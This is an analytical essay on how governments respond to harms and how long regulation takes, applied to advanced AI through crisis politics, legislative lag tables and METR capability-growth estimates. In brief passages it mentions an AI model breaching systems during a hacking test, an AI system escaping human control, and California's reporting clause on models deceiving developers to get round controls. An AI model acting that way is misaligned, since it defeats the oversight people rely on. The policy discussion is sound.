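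The federal record supports this view less well. Lieu and the others could write bills before a harm, but they couldn't get them passed, either before the breach or in the months after it. Members of both parties supported the bills, and the sponsors' announcement cited a poll in which 86 per cent of voters wanted a guaranteed means of shutting AI systems down. (An organisation that campaigns on AI policy commissioned the poll, so the real figure may be lower.) By 9 September, OpenAI was itself urging Congress to pass mandatory national rules. Despite the proposals, the public support and a recent example, what Kingdon called the politics stream was missing, because the president and the Speaker were opposed. A harm large enough to change their minds might have made the difference. An election might have too, but the breach got little mention in the one held that November.

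## Who uses a crisis, and for what ends

The senators who discussed the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Rivals with very different aims can use the same event, so political scientists who study crises are less confident about the direction of the response than people who expect an AI harm to move governments. Those people often assume it will move governments towards the rules they already favour.

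### The contest over what an event means

In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) define the term as the deliberate use of crisis language to change how much support politicians or policies have. Their theory is that after a disruptive event, people are unsure what happened and how much it matters, so office-holders and their critics compete to persuade them.

Politicians and critics compete first over how serious the event was. One politician calls it bad luck with no wider meaning, which implies that nobody is to blame and nothing needs to change. Another calls it a threat to a sound system that everyone should now defend. Critics say it exposed what had been wrong with the system all along. The choice of words is part of the contest, because widespread use of labels such as "crisis", "scandal" or "fiasco" can itself unsettle established ideas, as ’t Hart and Tindall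 point out in *Understanding crisis exploitation*, a study of how leaders talked about the 2008 economic downturn. After the invented ambulance failure, the mayor might talk about a freak software fault while the opposition leader talks about years of reckless cost-cutting, and both could do so before any engineer had read the logs.

Two further contests follow, one over blame and one over policy. In the first, critics decide whether to blame the people in charge, who decide whether to accept responsibility or deny it. In the second, people who want change can demand an overhaul or settle for smaller fixes, and defenders of the existing policy can reject any change or concede a little to relieve the pressure. If one side demands an overhaul and the other rejects any change, stalemate is likely unless one side has the votes to win.

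Boin and his co-authors compared fifteen cases to see who tends to win. Leaders did better when people saw the cause as outside the government's control, when they already had good standing with the media, and when experts rather than politicians ran the main inquiry. Long-serving leaders did worse, presumably because they had had time to fix the problem. Fifteen selected cases can't establish any of this firmly, and the researchers offered their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

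Two European elections show how widely the results of a crisis can differ for the government in office. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, was behind in the polls when the Elbe flooded in August 2002. He took visible charge of the response and narrowly won the election a month later. In March 2004 the Spanish government blamed Basque separatists for the Madrid train bombings as evidence mounted against Islamist militants, and it lost an election three days after the attack.

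A crisis can also ruin politicians without changing much policy, as the Dutch childcare scandal did. An AI harm may more often help politicians than ruin them, because a private company would usually be at fault. A head of government could condemn the company loudly, gain support and change nothing. A leader who had publicly opposed AI rules would be more exposed to blame and would have a strong reason to describe the harm as an isolated accident or a foreign threat.

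### Mass shootings and opposite laws

American gun law offers better evidence, because there have been many mass shootings and fifty state legislatures to respond to them. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They also listed 169 mass shootings. They counted a shooting only if it killed at least four people in a single incident unconnected with other crime, and at least three of the dead were neither relatives nor partners of the killer.

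One study compared each state's gun bills before and after a mass shooting with those in other states over the same years. Since mass shootings happen at more or less random times, an extra rise in the affected state is probably an effect of the shooting. The average rise was 15 per cent in the following year, or 2.4 more bills in a typical state, and each additional death raised the number by 2.3 per cent. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 per cent of gun deaths, so this is a large response to a small part of the problem. By a very rough estimate, it took about 125 deaths in ordinary gun murders to produce as many new bills as one death in a mass shooting.

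The laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republicans, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions more than doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change under Democrats. They also found no significant rise in laws tightening restrictions, except after shootings that killed ten or more people, and that result rests on only eleven cases, each covering one state in one year.

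The finding on loosening has weaknesses too. Two readers classified each law from a summary and disagreed about nearly half, so the analysis covers only the 37 per cent that both put in the same clear category. The method also can't detect a shooting's effect on the whole country, because it compares the state where the shooting happened with the other states.

Still, legislators openly explained why a shooting might call for more guns. After a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let judges take guns from people they considered dangerous. The following year, also in response to the shooting, it passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns in school. One Republican supporter said this "allows the good guys to stop the bad".

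Voters near a shooting don't seem to have wanted looser laws. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, estimated that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. But state legislators also answer to voters in other counties, and to letter writers and donors. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that opponents of gun control wrote more letters and gave more money, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. That may be changing. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected the gun-control side to be much readier with specific policies after future shootings than in the past.

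Using more AI would be the AI equivalent of arming teachers, and it is roughly how David Sacks wanted to deal with models that find software flaws. After a serious AI-enabled attack, one state might restrict AI agents, while another might remove rules that delay defensive agents and pay hospitals to install them. Both could claim to be preventing the next attack, and the second might be right, since these systems can be used for defence.

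### Whether crisis laws are bad laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks legislators in a crisis are likely to get things wrong whatever their motives. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out the four parts of her iron law. Congress legislates because of a crisis, when it knows little about what happened. It adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly. The resulting laws are bound to have flaws because financial markets change quickly, and American checks and balances make those flaws hard to remove.

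Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed a month after the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. The Act required listed companies to have audit committees made up of independent directors, which reformers had wanted for years. Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, counted four studies of whether such committees improved a company's performance, and none had found that they did. An audit committee's more natural purpose is to catch false accounts, but in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) she reported that research gave little support to the Act's rules as a way of doing that either. After passing the Act, Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from another costly requirement, an outside auditor's report on their internal controls.

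The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which has 848 pages, compared with 31 for the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. Congress left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies, and had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary. Romano suspects that delegating on this scale suits legislators, because Congress can take credit if the rules work and blame the agencies if they fail.

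The charge of haste fits Sarbanes-Oxley better than Dodd-Frank, which President Obama signed 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Some of the ready-made proposals in Dodd-Frank were also relevant to the crisis. In 2007, before the worst of it, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a federal agency to protect borrowers from dangerous loans, and unsafe mortgages turned out to be at the centre of the crisis. A proposal that predates a crisis may be irrelevant to it, or its author may have seen the problem early.

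John Coffee of Columbia Law School accepts that laws of this kind often contain flaws, but argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that waiting for calm would let the banks regain control. He uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a latent group, a large number of people with a common interest who each have too little at stake to organise. Investors, unlike banks, are such a group, so in ordinary years the banks get most of what they want. A crash gives a political entrepreneur a reason to take on the work of organising investors, and for a short time investors can win.

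Coffee doesn't think these victories last. He describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which reform is followed by half-hearted rules, weak enforcement and eventually partial repeal. By 2012 he could point to rules on executive pay that regulators had already relaxed. Later events fit the curve. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also the weaker rules and softer supervision that followed the 2018 law.

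Romano says that crisis laws are too hard to change, while Coffee says that they weaken too easily. They are partly talking about different things, since a statute's text can stay in force for decades while regulators write weak rules under it and seldom enforce them. An AI law passed after a disaster could have both problems, with definitions that no longer fit current systems and an agency that has stopped checking compliance.

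Research can't yet settle whether Romano or Coffee is right about the quality of crisis laws. Romano (2024) tested part of her theory and reported that financial crises are associated with legislation, and that the resulting laws have a larger regulatory impact than others. House leaders often brought such bills to a vote without a hearing and allowed few amendments, which supports her claim that Congress examines them less carefully. But Coffee would also expect crisis laws to have a larger impact, because he thinks crises make it possible to pass strong laws. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, notes that scholars cite the link between crises and financial laws both to explain why the laws are poor and to explain how useful reform happens at all.

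*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) challenges both the view that opportunistic activists stampede Congress and the view that entrenched interests design the laws for themselves. Both views may overstate how much a crisis determines the resulting law. *Dodd-Frank*, a paper from the Sheffield Political Economy Research Institute, finds that advocates got Warren's consumer agency through Congress because the financial industry was divided over it, though the way Congress works still prevented a more ambitious bill. AI companies are also divided, for example over openly released models, so what passes after a harm might depend on which companies objected to which provisions.

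The international response to the 2008 financial crisis made the G20, a group of large economies, the main forum for economic coordination, and gave central bankers and regulators more authority. Chatham House points out that poorer countries also hurt by the crisis had little say in the new rules. If the United States and China wrote the rules after an AI disaster, most other countries could also have little say.

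### The Patriot Act and the expiry date

Romano's remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) compares Sarbanes-Oxley, which has no sunset clause, with the Patriot Act, which has several. President Bush signed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. It gave police and intelligence agencies some powers they had wanted for years, including easier use of wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress had turned down similar requests in the 1990s.

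Sixteen of the Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent in March 2006. It kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned only in 2013. An expiry date is of limited use if the people who have to review a power can't find out how officials are using it.

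Another part of the Act, which had no expiry date, allowed investigators across the country to get warrants to search a home and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2010, about three-quarters of the requests for these warrants concerned drugs, and fewer than 1% concerned terrorism. The attacks had made it politically possible to pass a general police power.

The drafters of the 1938 drug law and Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs also had wish lists. Whether using a crisis to advance one is an abuse depends on how closely the proposal fits the harm. A requirement to test medicines before sale would have kept Elixir Sulfanilamide off the market, but a delayed-notice search in a drug case has nothing to do with hijacked aircraft.

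### When fear outruns the danger

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described another way a vivid event can produce bad law. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind. When a few people express alarm, others take it as evidence and talk about the danger too, which makes it still easier to think of. Some keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade, and they thought activists, companies and officials often start one on purpose.

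Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a chemical dump. From 1978 residents campaigned about illness there, national television covered the story, and in 1980 Congress created an expensive programme to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the alarm went well beyond the evidence. But the chemicals were real, and a study of a few hundred families can easily miss an effect on health, so the weak evidence of harm gave little reason to think the site was safe. Cascades can also spread complacency, if nobody wants to be the first to sound worried.

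People often cite the response to Three Mile Island as an overreaction. The Option Space, a newsletter that has examined past disasters for lessons about AI, recounts that the 1979 accident released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident, and officials contradicted one another in public. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors over the next few years. The newsletter attributes the lasting changes more to a sense of vulnerability than to radiation.

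Some evidence suggests that the reaction to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did harm. The Tennessee Valley's public power company shut two nuclear plants in 1985 under the closer scrutiny that followed the accident. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal-fired plants replaced the lost output almost exactly. Pollution rose nearby, and babies' health may have worsened as a result.

But the nuclear industry was already in decline before the accident, and the reforms dealt with real faults. The reactor's operators had misread what was happening and made it worse, so regulators demanded better training, clearer control rooms and proper emergency plans. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. American reactors later ran more reliably than before 1979. It seems that the public overestimated the harm from this accident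 and that regulators correctly saw how easily a worse one could happen.

### What people might use an AI harm for

Critics of AI regulation have made several versions of this argument. In 2023 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard warned that strict licensing and monitoring of AI models would concentrate power in governments and a few companies, and would probably not make anyone safer. His worry about surveillance is strongest for models that run on ordinary computers, because to control those a government would have to know what people do on their own machines. It is weaker for training frontier models, which requires enormous data centres that inspectors could visit without looking at anyone's laptop. After an attack, frightened legislators might not distinguish between these two cases.

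A real incident in November 2025 set off a dispute about open models. Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought companies were frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The hackers had used a closed model, so a ban on open ones would not have stopped them. But Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts, whereas no developer can take back a model that people have already downloaded. So a legislator could sincerely see the incident as an argument for rules on open models, even though those rules would benefit companies that compete with them.

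Sacks had made a similar accusation a month earlier, saying that Anthropic was using fear to capture its regulators. Large companies can afford compliance better than small ones, but whether a particular rule protects them depends on how legislators write it. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it gives a small competitor a modest advantage.

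A frightening event could also speed up the AI race. In January 2025, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, caused panic on the American stock market, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value in a day. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry to compete harder. Leicht considers the release a fairly minor technical event that the media reaction inflated. Some people would welcome a faster race under government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that Washington would take over the development of the most advanced AI within a few years, and argued that it would have to in order to beat China. For people who fear advanced AI itself, one of the worst outcomes would be a government responding to a disaster by building more of it.

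Leicht worries most that a harm will draw attention to the wrong danger. He compares this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border in the 1930s and that German tanks went around in 1940. He thinks the harm that does occur may be comparatively minor, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic, because AI developers have the strongest reasons to prevent the largest harms. Other people would then take over the debate. After a wave of job losses, for example, ministers would call in unions and employers, who may regard today's AI specialists as part of the cause.

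Whether this counts as misuse depends on who is judging. A girl whose classmates circulate fake nude pictures of her has suffered a serious harm, and a senator who responds with a law against such pictures is doing what she asked. An advocate who cited her case to support limits on frontier models would be closer to exploiting it. Attention to deepfakes has not ended the debate over AI regulation so far. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, and a year later members were introducing rival bills on frontier models.

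People who want strong action after a harm have a good answer to the general charge that they are exploiting it. Someone gains whatever the government does, even if it does nothing, and a company that calls a disaster an isolated incident is using it too. Similarly, Luca and colleagues say that a burst of gun legislation after a rare event need not be an overreaction, because it may be the only chance to pass changes that people had long wanted and deadlock had prevented. Waiting until experts agree on the causes, as Romano prefers, also makes sense only if the country can safely wait. A flawed banking law costs money until Congress repairs it, but if the next AI failure could be impossible to correct, delay might do much more harm than a clumsy rule.

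This answer applies better to rules that bind companies than to powers that governments give themselves. By Coffee's reasoning, duties on AI developers would weaken once the public lost interest, because the companies would keep opposing them. Surveillance powers have no opponents as well organised, and the agencies that use them have good reason to ask for their renewal, as they did with the Patriot Act for almost twenty years.

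## How long law takes after a harm, and how far AI moves meanwhile

It is better to pass a clumsy rule early than a careful one late, but only if time is short. So it helps to know how long laws have taken after past harms and what AI systems might be able to do by the time a new law takes effect.

### Four parts of the response lag

The response lag, the time from a harm to a binding rule in force, has four parts.

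1. Recognition: people notice that something has gone wrong and that it matters.
2. Attribution: investigators establish that an AI system caused or enabled the harm, and whose system it was.
3. Decision: a government or legislature chooses a rule and adopts it.
4. Start: the rule comes into force, after officials have written any detailed regulations and companies have had time to prepare.

A response comes in time only if these parts add up to less than the interval from the first recognised harm to the point of no return. Both periods start on the day of the harm, so slow recognition leaves legislators less time. If two parts overlap, as attribution and decision did after the fake Biden call, the shared time counts once.

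In the invented ambulance failure, people would recognize the harm within minutes and trace its cause in perhaps a few weeks, so most of the delay would come from deciding on a law and bringing it into force. Thalidomide, by contrast, went on sale in Britain in April 1958, and doctors did not connect it with birth defects until late 1961. Its seller withdrew it within days, but Parliament took almost seven more years to pass the Medicines Act, and the licensing of medicines began nearly three years after that. In the meantime, Britain relied on a committee that companies had voluntarily agreed to consult before selling a new drug.

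### Ten rules and their dates

The table lists ten rules that followed well-known harms. For the two drugs, the count starts when doctors identified the cause, so it leaves out the years when thalidomide was injuring children and nobody knew why.

| Harm | Rule | Adopted | In force | Months from harm to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale | 25 June 1938 | Same day | 8 |
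| Thalidomide (US), November 1961 | Proof that new drugs work | 10 October 1962 | Same day | 10 |
| Thalidomide (UK), December 1961 | Licensing of medicines | 25 October 1968 | 1 September 1971 | 117 |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Duty to notify other countries | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 6 |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 24 March 1989 | Greater liability for oil spills | 18 August 1990 | Same day | 17 |
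| Port Arthur shooting, 28 April 1996 | Near-ban on rapid-fire rifles and shotguns | 10 May 1996, as an agreement between governments | June 1996 to August 1998, state by state | 2 to 28 |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | Checks that borrowers can repay mortgages | 21 July 2010 | 10 January 2014 | 64 |
| Grenfell Tower fire, 14 June 2017 | Ban on combustible cladding on new tall blocks of flats | November 2018 | 21 December 2018 | 18 |
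| Grenfell Tower fire | Stricter approval of work on high-rise buildings | 28 April 2022 | 1 October 2023 | 76 |
| Fake Biden call, 21 January 2024 | Limits on AI voices in phone calls | 2 February 2024 | 8 February 2024 | Under 1 |

Using the slowest figure for Port Arthur, the median time from harm to law is between 17 and 18 months. The table includes only harms that led to a law, so this median isn't typical of harms in general.

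A law can also take effect gradually, which a single date doesn't show. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, everyone knew within hours what had happened and whose ship it was. The Oil Pollution Act made shipowners liable for more of the damage as soon as President Bush signed it. It also required tankers to have double hulls, which make a spill less likely when a ship runs aground, but owners could phase out their older ships over many years. The last deadline was in 2015, nearly 26 years after the spill.

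Twelve days after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania, Australia's federal and state governments agreed on strict gun controls. A national committee had recommended much of the package in 1990. But most gun law in Australia belongs to the states and territories, so each had to change its own, and the slowest took more than two years. An international agreement on AI could face a similar delay, and it would involve governments that are much less willing to cooperate than Australian states.

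The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. The Grenfell fire killed 72 people in a London tower block after flames spread up its cladding. A 2009 fire in another London tower, Lakanal House, had killed six people, and in 2013 a coroner asked the government to make its fire-safety guidance clearer. The government still hadn't finished revising it when Grenfell burned. Counted from the Lakanal House fire, the cladding ban took more than nine years. Historians measuring how long governments took to respond to rogue AI agents may likewise start from an incident that most people have forgotten.

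### AI laws that have yet to start

The main laws on advanced AI didn't follow a single harm, so the only lag we can measure is the time between their adoption and their taking effect. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after Governor Hochul signed it. An Illinois law requires audits beginning in 2028, at least 17 months after the Hugging Face breach.

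The European Union has taken the longest. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were to start that month too, but legislators postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

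Delays like these have practical reasons. An audit requirement is of little use until there are qualified auditors, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Until audits are compulsory, though, outside researchers see only what companies let them see. Anthropic has offered six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but the company can presumably withdraw the offer.

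### The growth calculation

If some measure of AI ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over a lag of *L* months. With a doubling time of four months and the 17-month lag of the Oil Pollution Act, that factor is 2^4.25, or about 19.

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

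The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Results from later models suggest that it did. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those two points alone imply a doubling time of a little under five months.

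By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

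| Lag | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Chernobyl) | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 17 months (*Exxon Valdez*) | 26 times | 19 times | 5.4 times |
| 28 months (Port Arthur, slowest state) | 220 times | 128 times | 16 times |

Suppose the best model can do a 40-hour task on the day of a harm. If task length doubles every four months, the best model 17 months later could do tasks of about 760 hours, more than four months of full-time work. The legislators would have written their rule with the 40-hour model in mind. A trend observed for only a few years can't support extending this calculation much further. Over the 117 months that Britain took to license medicines, task length would grow more than 600-million-fold.

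The same calculation can estimate how much time is available for a response. If the point of no return comes when the horizon is *k* times its length at the first harm, the time available is *d* × log₂(*k*), where *d* is the doubling time. For a tenfold increase, that is about 13 months with a four-month doubling and 23 months with a seven-month one. A law that took 17 months would be in time only with the seven-month doubling. Nobody knows *k* or whether such a threshold exists.

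The growth in the length of tasks AI can complete suggests that the systems a law has to deal with may be very different from the one that prompted it, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous they will be. A model that can work on a problem for a week isn't five times as dangerous as one that can work for a day, and it may be no more dangerous if its safeguards hold and it has no access to anything important. But even a small gain in capability could matter a great deal if it is the last thing an attacker needs.

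Direct estimates of the time available vary widely. In a November Mother Jones article, Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would fall. The magazine found that even most people who fear such outcomes thought they were more likely to be a few years away. Of the ten rules in the table, only the robocall ruling would clearly have been in force six months after the harm, while seven would have been in force after three years.

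### Evidence for slower progress

METR's measurements are imprecise, particularly for the newest models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The measure also requires success in only half of attempts, which is a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the horizon is much shorter at 80 per cent, and that there are no data at 95 or 99 per cent, the levels that matter for work people have to rely on. METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at stricter standards to grow too.

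METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR chose tasks unlike real jobs. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few include a penalty for mistakes. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate trial at the research group Epoch AI, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

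Records from inside AI companies may be the best evidence for slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart put the OpenAI figure 33 times higher. But that gap is only about five doublings, which would delay a given ability by 20 months if each doubling takes four months. More importantly, Naam claims that the real-world figure at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, legislators have much more time than the growth table suggests.

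OpenAI's own figures show its agents improving rapidly on longer tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them.

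Progress could also speed up if AI systems help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that by the end of the period the speedup was mostly due to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. If the acceleration is real and continues, the doubling time would shrink during the lag, and a calculation with a fixed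 *d* would understate the change.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Delay also makes a technology harder to change, even if the doubling time stays constant. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology most easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

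Companies began selling leaded petrol in the United States in 1923, for example, when few engines depended on it. By the time evidence of widespread harm had built up decades later, manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around lead. The country did not finish removing it from petrol for cars until 1996.

In the ambulance case, suppose fifty other cities have bought the same agent and let most of their dispatchers go. On the first morning, the head of government knows much more about the danger than she did a year earlier, but she can't just order those cities to switch the agent off, because too few dispatchers would be left to answer the calls. Both deciding on a rule and putting it into effect would take longer than when only one city used the agent.

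The dilemma has exceptions. Tests can reveal some dangers before a technology spreads, and countries eventually got rid of leaded petrol and CFCs. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies, and ways of using them, that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. A city can keep the option to stop using the agent by employing enough trained dispatchers to take over, though it would be paying for people it may never need.

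### What can shorten the lag

Governments can act much faster than the table suggests when they already have the power to do so. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Six days later, the government used an existing power to issue a temporary order reclassifying many semi-automatic weapons. The order stopped most people from buying them, which prevented a rush of purchases while Parliament wrote a ban. The ban took effect on 12 April, four weeks after the attack.

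American cybersecurity officials have a similar power over federal agencies. In December 2020 they learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in software from the company SolarWinds, and the same day they ordered civilian agencies to disconnect it. The order didn't cover private companies that used the software. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 applied to a private company, but it relied on export-control powers that Congress had written for another purpose.

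Regulators can also write lasting rules quickly under an existing statute. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. The FDA issued rules on tamper-resistant packaging about five weeks later, with the first deadlines in February 1983. It could act this quickly because it already regulated drug packaging and the remedy was simple.

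Companies often act even faster. Tylenol's maker recalled about 31 million bottles within a week of the deaths, and OpenAI paused some of its work in September 2026 within days of a further incident. The Hugging Face breach also seems to have changed what OpenAI's researchers work on. OpenAI reports that their documented time on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and that it grew faster after the breach.

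A pause only helps while it lasts, unlike a recall, which removes the dangerous product. If every frontier developer stopped for two weeks and the doubling time was four months, the pause would hold back growth of about 8 per cent. A pause would have to last many months to cover the time a legislature usually needs to pass a law, and competitors would overtake a company that paused alone.

Emergency measures therefore help most when they cover everyone who could cause the harm and last until a permanent rule is ready. For AI agents, a government would need the power to restrict all the developers in its jurisdiction at once. It would still need other governments to do the same, and a power that strong could do damage if leaders used it carelessly.

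### Harms that happen again

Missing the first case matters less for harms that recur. If a harm of constant size occurs once a month, a 17-month lag means about 17 more cases before the rule takes effect, but the rule can still prevent later ones. Fake sexual images, robocalls, fraud and dangerous advice from chatbots all recur in this way. People are harmed during the lag, and with AI the number of cases may grow, but a law can still help however late it comes.

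A law passed too late for one harm can still prevent a different one. Frances Kelsey used the 1938 drug law to block thalidomide's approval in the United States more than twenty years after the law passed.

It is less clear whether a law passed after a large cyberattack or an AI-assisted epidemic would come in time. A country could survive the first one and pass a law that prevents a second, so acting afterwards would still be worthwhile. But the first might kill millions of people, and if AI systems improved during the lag, the second could come before the law did and be worse. If an AI system escaped human control for good, a law passed afterwards would be too late, so the time available to pass one has to be counted from an earlier, smaller failure, such as the breach of July 2026, if leaders recognise it as a warning at all.

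## What can be made ready before an event

Governments can prepare part of their response before any harm occurs. People who hold any of the three views can favour this, though they want different preparations. Those who think only a disaster will move governments want drafts and treaties ready for the short time when leaders might sign them. Those who think governments would miss or forget a single harm want better reporting and faster investigation. Those who think waiting is too late want rules already in force, preferably ones that tighten without another vote. They also worry that a government with a good plan for the day after a disaster will try less hard to prevent one.

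In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) accepts that prevention still matters most for the gravest risks. But prevention can fail, and AI companies' safety policies mostly don't specify how companies, governments and others would act together if it does.

### What developers have to report

Officials can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

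- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

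Only the last of these requires no harm. If thieves copied the weights of a very dangerous model, its developer might have nothing to report under this law until someone was killed or injured. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer may never learn of the injury, because it can see the theft but not what the thieves do with the weights. New York and Illinois also set high thresholds for reporting, although New York requires reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

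The Hugging Face breach probably fell below these thresholds. It injured nobody, so in California only the clause on deception could apply, and that clause excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking ability counts as one of those tests. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, but another company might not disclose a similar one.

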